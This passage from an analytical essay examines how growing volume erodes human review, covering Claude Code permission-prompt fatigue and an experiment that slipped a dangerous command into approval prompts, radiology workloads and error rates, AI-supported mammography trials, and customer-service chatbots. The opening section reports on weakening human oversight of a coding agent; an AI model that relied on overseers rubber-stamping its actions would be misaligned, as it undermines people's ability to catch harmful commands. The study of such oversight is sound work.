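Claude Code can also ask for permission before it acts, for example before it runs a command that deletes files. These prompts come before code review and serve a different purpose, but they show how people behave when they have to make many small approvals. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code (2026)* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

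Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve commands without reading them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

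That decline is some of the most direct evidence that having more to approve makes people less careful with each approval. However, the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw only a few. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

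Users push back more often on larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections surely reflect what the user wants rather than safety concerns. But the difference also fits the earlier model of scarce reviewer time, in which reviewers stop paying close attention to low-stakes decisions first. Asking people to approve fewer, more important things might therefore lead to more real review in the same number of hours.

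Anthropic made automated checking the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Users at business customers that adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. More enthusiastic users may have adopted it first, so automated checking may not have caused the whole increase. If it caused any of the increase, removing one human check has left more changes waiting for the next human check.

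### Does demand for AI research have a ceiling?

Demand for most software could eventually saturate, as it did for cloth, once people have the programs they want. It is harder to say when an AI developer would have enough research. A better model can earn more from users, help with the next round of research, and keep the company ahead of its competitors. Staying ahead depends on what competitors do, so a company might keep paying for improvements that users hardly notice.

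Computing still limits the volume of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the trend of delegating AI development to AI could lead to a system that designs its own successor, but only "given enough compute". Suppose an experiment costs $1,000, with $400 for people's work and $600 for computing. If AI cuts the cost of people's work to $40, the total falls only to $640. At ε = 2, the number of experiments would rise about 2.4-fold, whereas a tenfold fall in the whole price would raise it a hundredfold. A company that couldn't get more chips couldn't run even 2.4 times as many experiments of the same size.

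A shortage of computing power would slow the growth in experiments more than the growth in the code, analyses and proposals that agents produce around them. Reviewers could then face much more work even if the number of big training runs barely changed. The company also wants more from research than code, and it may use some of what it saves on code to check results more carefully.

Demand could also keep growing until something other than the market stops it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to pause AI development worldwide. Anthropic would have less reason to ask for this if it expected its own demand for research to level off soon.

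## Radiology: more scans for a limited number of readers

Radiologists are doctors who read X-rays and other scans and report their findings to the doctor who ordered them. Like code reviewers, they have seen their work grow faster than their numbers, but a hospital can rarely leave a scan unread, whereas a software company can accept a code change without review. The growth in scanning also began well before AI could read a scan. For most of this history, radiologists interpreted scans themselves rather than checking a machine's reading, so the evidence mainly concerns how rising volume affects human attention.

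### From film to screens

In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital systems that let radiologists call up scans on a screen. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, treats what followed as a case of elastic demand. The median time to report an X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients whom the emergency department sent home, and from 84 hours to 35 for patients it admitted. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60%, mostly because doctors ordered more scans at each visit. Doctors had once kept whole-body CT, which builds a detailed picture from many X-ray slices, for exceptional injuries, but it became common once results came quickly.

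Mousa also cites a study, conducted at Vancouver General Hospital according to the article, in which radiologists' output rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of going filmless. Better scanners probably account for much of the CT gain. *Dictation Turnaround Time and Productivity Following PACS Implementation* (Lepanto, Paré and colleagues, 2005), which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, put the CT gain at 46% and noted that it coincided with the arrival of scanners that capture several slices at once. Reiner, Siegel and Hooper timed four radiologists and found that they needed 16.2% less time to read a CT scan on screen than on film, which would let a radiologist read about 19% more scans in the same hours.

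These figures don't establish that demand for scans was elastic. If the halved wait caused the whole 60% rise in imaging, the elasticity with respect to waiting time was only about 0.7. But waiting is one part of the full price. If it made up half of that price, halving the wait lowered the full price by a quarter, and ε would be about 1.6. The RAND elasticity of about 0.2 doesn't show whether demand was elastic either, because it measured how patients respond to their bills.

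### What else raised the number of scans

The most direct test did not find that going digital increased scanning. *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)* compared a British hospital trust that introduced digital imaging with three control trusts. The share of inpatients who had a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 10.2% in the trust that went digital, but it rose by more in the other three. The study covered only one trust that went digital, over a few years, and a shortage of scanners or money could have limited the number of scans there.

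Data from American health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed premium, also give reason to doubt that faster reports were the main cause. According to HealthExec's *JAMA: Advanced imaging use surged since mid-'90s, even in HMOs*, CT scans rose from 52 to 149 per 1,000 members between 1996 and 2010, and MRI scans rose from 17 to 65. X-ray use grew by only 1.2% a year, although in Lepanto and colleagues' study the wait for a report fell more for X-rays (46%) than for CT scans (16%). Doctors seem to have wanted what the newer scanners could show. Demand for plain X-rays may also have been closer to saturation already.

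These organisations receive no additional premium for a scan, so the growth in their scanning suggests that payment per scan wasn't the whole cause. UCSF's *Study finds rise in rate of diagnostic imaging in managed care* (2008) reports a similar increase among 377,000 patients of another managed-care plan. According to Diagnostic Imaging, CT and MRI use in that plan grew at nearly identical rates for the abdomen, spine, chest and nervous system, although patients' symptoms are unlikely to have increased so evenly.

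Ageing has a modest effect on the number of scans. Issue Number One reports that older Americans have at least twice as many scans as other people. If they have exactly twice as many, and their share of the population rises from 13 to 18%, scans per person rise by only about 4%. Issue Number One also describes emergency doctors who order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits or because they have no time for a full examination, which shifts work to radiologists.

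The number of scans can also fall while reading stays fast. AuntMinnie's *New study confirms stabilization of imaging use* reports that scans per 1,000 Medicare patients rose from 3,873 in 2003 to 4,422 in 2008, then fell to 3,410 by 2016. Digital systems can't explain this 23% fall, though they might have raised scanning to a new level before it. AuntMinnie's *CT bucks trend of flat imaging use rates* reports that CT use, unlike other imaging, rose again in the last years of the data.

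If scans became easier to get and nothing else changed, we would expect doctors to start ordering them for patients less likely to have a relevant finding. That doesn't seem to have happened with CT at a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. In *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours*, Lamberts, Kasalak and colleagues (2025) examined 2,494 urgent CT scans of the head and neck from 2009 to 2023. The number of scans rose 80%, but the share that showed nothing relevant stayed around 65%, probably because new guidelines for stroke and injury created valuable uses for CT. For MRI, the share that showed nothing relevant rose to 74%, which is more consistent with overuse, but this result is based on only 264 scans.

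### Minutes per scan and seconds per image

Mayo Clinic records show that the amount of review per scan can look different depending on the unit used to measure it. *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging* (McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) counted every CT and MRI scan at the clinic from 1999 to 2010, 1.5 million in total, and every image in them. The last three figures in each column follow from those counts, assuming an eight-hour day.

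| | 1999 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per year | 84,409 | 147,336 |
| Images read per radiologist per minute | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| Images per scan | 110 | 640 |
| Seconds per image | 21 | 3.7 |
| Radiologist minutes available per scan | 38 | 40 |

McDonald and colleagues' figures imply that the number of radiologists on CT and MRI each day at Mayo rose from about 26 to 48, slightly faster than the number of scans, so the time available for each scan didn't fall. They emphasise the time per image, however, which fell by more than 80%, and Radiology Business reports that Mayo hired more radiologists but not enough to keep up.

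Review time per scan did not fall at Mayo when volume rose 75%, because the clinic could hire more radiologists. Whether the depth of review fell depends on what the additional images contain. Many are thinner slices of the same organs, which a radiologist can scroll through quickly, but they can also reveal small, previously invisible abnormalities. Reading the thinner slices as carefully as before would take more than 40 minutes. *Increased Cross-sectional Imaging Workload for the Radiologist* (Singh, Aviv and colleagues, 2012) compared one week in 1999 with one in 2012 at another institution and found that the average CT scan there had also grown, from 109 images to 774. It concluded that the additional images had cancelled any time that digital systems originally saved.

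Other hospitals hired fewer people. At St George's in London, monthly examinations rose 30% between 2002 and 2006 while the number of radiologists rose 15%, according to AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times*. Examinations per radiologist therefore rose 13%, which faster reading on screens could explain without radiologists being any less careful.

Groningen's evening and night shifts are more worrying. Urgent head and neck scans created 130% more work in 2023 than in 2009, measured in units that weight each scan by its difficulty, but the number of staff on a shift stayed the same. If radiologists were fully busy in 2009, each unit of work got less than half as much time in 2023. They probably had some quiet hours in 2009, so the real reduction is smaller. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) reports that on-call work at another Dutch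 hospital quadrupled between 2006 and 2020.

Radiologists can also absorb growth by working longer. US caseloads have risen about 31% since 2018, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*. The busiest quarter of radiologists read about 31% more scans than in 2018, but they also work nearly 20% more shifts, so they read only about 9% more per shift. More scans per radiologist therefore don't always mean less time per scan.

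### Do busier radiologists miss more?

Making radiologists hurry seems to cause mistakes. In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They missed something major in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that the radiologists Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin warn against generalising from such small studies. Suddenly doubling someone's speed is also a harsher change than the gradual growth in workload most hospitals have seen.

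Larger studies use ordinary hospital records. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers 16 specialists in brain and spine imaging at one American hospital from 2014 to 2020. The specialists' colleagues found 643 errors, partly by re-reading scans picked at random.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
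| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

The 67-to-90 band overlaps with the one above it because it comes from a finer division of the same data. Its error rate was 2.26 times the rate on the quietest shifts. The drop above 90 is based on few shifts. If every shift had been as accurate as the quietest ones, the hospital would have had about 43% fewer detected errors per scan.

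Ivanovic and colleagues didn't adjust for the length of shifts or the difficulty of scans. If busy shifts contain more easy scans, the true effect of volume could be larger. But longer shifts also contain more scans, so part of the difference may come from tiredness rather than less time per scan.

*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* is much larger, covering 2.9 million examinations at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Reviewers found major errors in 0.15% of them. Shifts with at least one such error averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts, but this difference is not evidence that volume made radiologists less accurate. A shift with 120 scans has twice as many chances of an error as a shift with 60, and the number of scans per shift varied widely, with a standard deviation of 60. With a constant error rate per scan, shifts with an error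 would average about 68 + 60² ÷ 68, or 121 scans. The finding that errors peaked after the tenth hour of work is better evidence of fatigue.

Reading time alone is a poor measure of care. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* describes a study of 564 scans with errors and 1,019 without. Radiologists spent longer on the scans they got wrong, 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8, presumably because these were harder. They also read more scans during the shifts in which they made errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports no clear difference in reading time, based on 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays with errors. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if the same radiologist had spent less time on the same scan.

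Ivanovic and colleagues also note that error rates in radiology have stayed fairly constant since researchers first measured them in 1949, despite the enormous growth in scanning. Better images may have made up for heavier workloads. These studies make it likely that very busy shifts increase mistakes, but they don't show that radiology as a whole has become less accurate.

### Rules that protect coverage but not depth

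People still read nearly every scan. *Imaging Market Share Analysis Shows 28% of Image Interpretation Performed by Non-Radiologists* reports that in 2022 radiologists interpreted 97.3% of Medicare patients' CT scans and 72.1% of all their imaging, while other clinicians interpreted the rest.

American rules make it hard to use AI to read scans without a doctor. Mousa explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, separates software that assists a doctor from software that works alone. With assistive software, a licensed physician has to read the scan and sign the report, and the maker only has to show that the product performs as well as others already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject any scan it can't handle reliably, such as a blurred picture or one from an unusual scanner. The FDA is stricter with autonomous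 tools because one hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is one of the few tools the FDA allows to work without a doctor. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease, and it needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils them, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

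Insurance is a further obstacle, because malpractice insurers now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed and signed. One insurer, Berkley, has a clause titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports might therefore have to pay for the software's errors itself, and diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts. The maker of IDx-DR deals with this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if the clinics follow the FDA's conditions.

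None of these rules sets a minimum time for the physician to read a scan. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that radiologists read at most six CT or MRI scans an hour, and its Japanese counterpart recommended at most four in 2022. The American College of Radiology has no such guideline, according to Ivanovic and colleagues. When scan volume grows, an American hospital has to keep coverage near 100%, but it can let radiologists spend less time on each scan or let reports take longer.

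Software can make it easier to check afterwards how thoroughly a radiologist read a scan. An article in the ACR Bulletin cites a $2 million settlement reached after a radiologist's subpoenaed keystrokes revealed lax reading. Such records weaken Shavell's point about care that courts can't observe, but someone has to sue before anyone looks at them.

### Longer waits and higher pay

If hospitals can't cut coverage, a shortage of radiologists should lead to longer waits and higher pay. *Turnaround Times for Radiology Reports* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 2.6 million outpatient scans for Medicare patients, in which the average wait for a report was about 0.1 days in both 2014 and 2021 but rose to 0.193 days in 2023. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports a further increase of 27% in 2024. Through 2023, most patients still got a same-day reading, but the share who waited at least a day rose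 2.5-fold. The Medicare study used billing claims, which don't record the exact time of a scan or report.

This is roughly how a queue behaves as reviewers approach full load. Years of growth have little effect, and then waits jump. The researchers suggest that radiologists may be at or near their maximum capacity. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also reports that the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, so the jump in waits reflects supply as well as demand.

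Radiologists also seem to have prioritized the more important scans. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that waits that year grew by 49% for ultrasound and 35% for X-rays, but by only 12% for CT and 5% for MRI. Doctors may need CT and MRI results sooner, for example before a cancer patient's next visit. But CT and MRI scans also pay radiologists better than X-rays do, so the difference isn't clear evidence that radiologists order their work by urgency.

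Vacancies and longer waits are more convincing signs of a radiologist shortage than rising pay. Mousa reports that radiologists earned $520,000 on average in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015, and that vacancy rates were at record highs. But American consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so real pay rose by only about a tenth. Radiologists may have earned some of that increase by reading more scans. *Radiologist burnout* notes that falling payment per scan has pushed them to read more to maintain their income.

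The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024), but imaging grew faster. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, but the new trainees will take years to qualify. Predictions about AI may have made the shortage worse. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* reports that in 2020 graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places, as students came to see the career as risky. Graduates of foreign schools could have taken the other places, so the effect on the number of radiologists is uncertain.

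The ACR expects the workforce to be 20.9% larger in 2055 than today if people keep leaving at the recent rate. It projects demand to grow 17% for MRI and 25% for CT over the same period, so the shortage would stay about the same. But caseloads have recently grown by almost 5% a year. At that rate, they would grow more in five years than the ACR projects for three decades.

### How radiologists read with software beside them

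Mammography (breast X-ray imaging) provides an early warning about human review of machine output. In the 1990s, developers built software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and early trials suggested that it helped radiologists find more cancers. According to Mousa, the FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of American mammograms.

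Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 ordinary clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. The software flagged more images and doctors did 20% more biopsies, but they found no more cancer. Later reviews found that a second human reader did better than the software. Medicare stopped the additional payment in 2018, after it had helped spread a tool that created work for doctors without clearly benefiting patients.

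Radiologists' reliance on the marks may have been part of the problem. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with the software's prompts, and a different group read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while the others found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers that the software had missed. Many readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that the film showed no cancer. A 2011 review of other computer aids found that clinicians who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who received no advice.

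Differences between the two groups of specialists could explain some of the 2004 result. People may also read test films differently from real ones. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammographers in which accuracy on a test set was essentially unrelated to accuracy with patients. But the data from real patients in clinics also show no gain in cancers found.

This kind of reliance can weaken review even when the number of scans does not grow. Every mammogram in the experiment still had a human reader, so counting how many were reviewed would not have revealed the problem. The problem is closer to the over-trust that Lijo tested than to a shortage of reviewer time, though a radiologist with a long queue has more reason to accept a reassuring answer.

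### How much of this AI explains

AI accounts for little of the growth in scanning so far. Imaging had already risen 60% by 2008, but CheXNet, the pneumonia-detecting model that Mousa treats as the start of the current generation, did not appear until 2017. Most AI tools detect a single finding in one kind of image. In 2025 only about 30% of American radiologists used AI in their routine work, according to Issue Number One, though other surveys found that about half use it at all. The jump in waiting times came while AI use was still limited.

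AI may not have saved much of radiologists' time either. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* assessed how recent imaging research would affect radiologists if hospitals adopted it. It concluded that more than 86% of the studies mainly about AI would increase their work, mostly through additional processing and interpretation. This was a judgement about research from around 2020, not a measurement in hospitals. But Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One in 2026 that current tools still give him more to check and more decisions to make.

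Even a tool that does speed up reading can save only a limited part of a radiologist's day. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut that time by 20%, it would free about 7% of their day. Radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans would gain more.

AI could raise scan volume more by speeding up scanning than by helping radiologists read the images. René Vidal, an engineering and radiology professor, says in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) that AI can produce high-quality MRI images from fewer measurements, so each machine can handle more patients. This is the first step in the hypothesis, in which scans get cheaper but radiologists take as long as before to read them. If hospitals widely adopt faster scanning, the number of scans could grow even where a shortage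 of machines now limits it. This effect on volume remains largely untested.

### The dispute over dropping the reader

Larger savings would require hospitals to leave some scans to software. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* cites estimates that radiologists' workload could fall to about 53% if AI handled the examinations that were very likely or very unlikely to show disease. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, has said that hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that hospital leaders argue for replacement by pointing to cost savings and AI's performance in screening mammography, and say that regulations are an obstacle.

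Seth, a radiologist, replies that most AI tools detect one kind of abnormality, while a complex scan requires someone to assess dozens of organs and interpret them in light of the patient's history. He adds that vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so without a radiologist, no one would be clearly accountable for mistakes. He works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and so has an interest in keeping them as customers. His point about accountability still holds, and better models alone wouldn't resolve the problem.

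Seth also argues that the savings would be small, because radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. This is a good argument against pressure to cut costs, but a weaker one against pressure to handle more scans, because patients may be waiting for scans that nobody has time to read.

Removing the easy scans would also reduce reading time by less than it reduces the number of scans. Suppose 60 of 100 chest X-rays are normal and take a minute each, while the other 40 take three minutes each. If AI handles the normal ones, radiologists read 60% fewer X-rays but save only a third of their time. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that the remaining cases would be more tiring, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become less sure what one looks like. It suggests sending them a random selection of X-rays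 that the AI has classified as normal. A hospital could also use these readings to check how often the AI is wrong.

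## Screening programmes and customer service: less review at fixed volume

A breast-screening programme decides in advance whom to invite and how often, whereas hospitals scan as many patients as doctors refer. Norway's programme invites about 680,000 women aged 50 to 69 every two years, according to Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. About 75% of them attend, which makes roughly 255,000 examinations a year. Making the scans cheaper to read would not change that number unless the programme changed its rules. Screening is therefore a good place to check whether AI reduces human review when demand is saturated.

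### The second reader

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram so that they miss fewer cancers. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain this because they lack experienced breast radiologists. The second reading is an obvious place to save time, since screening detects cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred and both readers usually just confirm that a mammogram is normal. The Danish Health Authority has recommended replacing the first reader with AI if that proves efficient, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*.

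Ilse Vejborg, who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, estimates in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) that a reading takes one to three minutes. At two minutes each, Norway's second readings would take about 8,500 hours a year, which is the most time that dropping them could save.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on what happens without a second reader comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to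 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, a drop from two readings per woman to about 1.1. The detection rates below come from the same source. The recall and false-positive rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

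| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests (interim) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (interim) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

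Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, matter most here because they include those that the readers missed. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in these cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This makes a large increase unlikely but doesn't establish a decrease. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89.

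The higher share of cancers found is harder to interpret. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the remaining additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them raises the share without helping anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that a real benefit is more likely, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that there is no direct evidence yet that AI-supported screening improves survival.

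In the only randomised trial with full results, women did at least as well, and probably better, with much less human reading. But the trial both removed most second readings and gave the remaining readers an AI assistant. A third group, with AI marks and two radiologists for every woman, would have shown what the second reader still adds.

### The Danish programme

Denmark's Capital Region made a similar change to its routine screening in November 2021. Vejborg says the main goal was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. One senior radiologist now reads the examinations the AI scores as low-risk, and two read the rest. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened in the eleven months after it.

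| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Readings saved | – | 33.5% |

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain part of the difference. The typical gap since a woman's previous screening grew from 845 to 993 days, which gave cancers five more months to grow. Vejborg's figures provide some evidence that this doesn't explain the whole rise in detection. Among women with gaps of 2.33 to 2.66 years, the detection rate rose from 0.64% to 0.96%. It also rose among women with shorter and longer gaps, though those increases could be due to chance. The drop in recalls is less impressive than it looks, because the recall rate was unusually high just before the AI was introduced and had been about 2.5% in the previous screening round.

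In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled the published studies and found that gains in detection were larger and more precisely estimated in studies without random assignment. This is a general reason for caution, because confounding would produce the same pattern.

The Danish data also suggest that a second reading of low-risk mammograms might find little. By the end of 2022, single readers had examined 53,438 low-risk mammograms and found 14 cancers. At one to three minutes per reading, that is 64 to 191 hours of radiologist time per cancer. A second reader would probably have found fewer additional cancers. But the programme can't count the cancers that both the AI and the single reader missed until they appear, and in February 2026 Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next subject to study.

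The programme can also choose how much reading to cut. At first it sent examinations with scores up to 5 to a single reader, and in May 2022 it raised the limit to 7. The change required no new technology and no growth in the number of women invited.

### Reading faster, and not reading at all

Germany's screening programme kept two readers for each mammogram, but AI may have changed how long they look. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, where radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The software labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the others.

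That doesn't prove the label made them hurry, since normal mammograms may always be quicker to read, and the researchers couldn't time readings done without AI. They do suggest that radiologists may trust the label because people tend to trust machines, much as readers using the older mammography software seem to have been reassured when it left no mark. The German software also guarded against radiologists' mistakes. If a radiologist called a highly suspicious examination normal, the software showed an alert prompting them to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

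After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, and the recall rate was about the same. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI mainly to get through examinations labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Radiologists had found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 such examinations in the AI group. Without those readings, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, and the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. A programme seeking further savings could therefore plausibly argue for removing the last human reader from most mammograms.

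The case for less review depends on the software behaving the same way across sites and versions. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites, its scores shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, that update would halve the share of those cancers that only one radiologist sees. Another update could perform worse, so a programme that relies on one reader has to keep testing the AI.

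### Customer service

Demand for customer service may be nearly as fixed, since people mostly contact a company when something has gone wrong. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a forum post, argues that "there really is a lump of calls to answer" and puts the cost of each call at $2 to $10 for a person and a few cents for an AI agent. However, time on hold is a large part of what deters people from asking for help. If answers become instant, people may ask about problems they now solve themselves or give up on.

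Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has fallen year-over-year for eight quarters in a row, after no such declines from 2009 until then. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, other office work kept growing while call centres stalled, so a general slump in office jobs is an unlikely cause. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

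Cost is clearly part of the motive. Revelio Labs reports that TP, a global call-centre operator, aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cuts. It also reports that the head of TaskUs, a competitor, has said AI agents could make customer support 25 to 50% cheaper.

The Philippines is an important exception. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of about 3.7%, and now employ 1.68 million, the economist JC Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also describes overseas call-centre employment as still rising fast. Some of this work may have moved from richer countries, which would raise Philippine employment even if customers made no more calls. The Philippine total also includes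 business services other than call centres. But if AI lowers the price of outsourcing and clients buy more of it, demand may be more elastic than the forum post assumes.

Punongbayan warns that industry totals don't isolate the effect of AI, because hiring might have been stronger without it. Job growth shows some signs of slowing. The industry cut its best-case 2028 target from 2.5 million to 2.14 million jobs, and Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that revenue is still rising while employment growth slows.

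The number of agents doesn't reliably show how many problems customers have. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. If every agent improved that much, companies would need 13% fewer agents to handle the same number of issues, but as many as before if the number of issues rose by 15%.

### Does anyone check the chatbot?

Employment figures also can't show how much checking people do. When AI suggests a reply to an agent, the agent can read it before sending it. When a chatbot answers directly, the customer is usually the first person to read the answer and may not know enough to spot a mistake. A company that switches from suggested replies to a chatbot can eliminate human review of those answers even if it handles no more questions than before.

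Companies could use some of the freed staff to check samples of chatbot conversations. eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What's left for human agents?* cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 85% of service leaders were expanding human agents' responsibilities as AI reduced the number of contacts. The added responsibilities might include checking AI answers, but they might equally be harder calls or sales. The survey is therefore weak evidence that agents review AI work, and it is reported secondhand by a company that sells staff testing.

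Some companies have found that they cut too many staff. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company started recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts the same year. It had credited a voice bot with reducing calls, but the staff union said that calls were rising. Both companies felt the effects of their mistake fairly quickly, through unhappy customers or an overloaded phone line, but a company may never learn of a wrong answer that a customer believes.

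### Which pressure is stronger?

Cost pressure can reduce human review even when volume doesn't grow. Pressure to increase volume may reduce it further. One reason to expect this is that each successive cut to review saves less than the last when volume is fixed, but can add more output than the last when review is the bottleneck.

Suppose reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of 300 decisions a week, which takes 100 hours at $60 an hour. In the second column below, the organisation needs only those 300 decisions. In the third, it keeps all 100 hours of review, and each additional decision is worth $50. Neither column subtracts the cost of errors.

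| Cut in review time | Weekly saving with 300 decisions | Weekly gain from additional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 10 minutes | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| 10 to 5 minutes | $1,500 | $30,000 |
| 5 to 2.5 minutes | $750 | $60,000 |

At fixed volume, each cut in review lowers the weekly bill once and leaves less to cut next time. With strong unmet demand, each cut is more tempting than the last, but only while buyers still want more decisions at $50 each. Once they have enough, the second column applies again.

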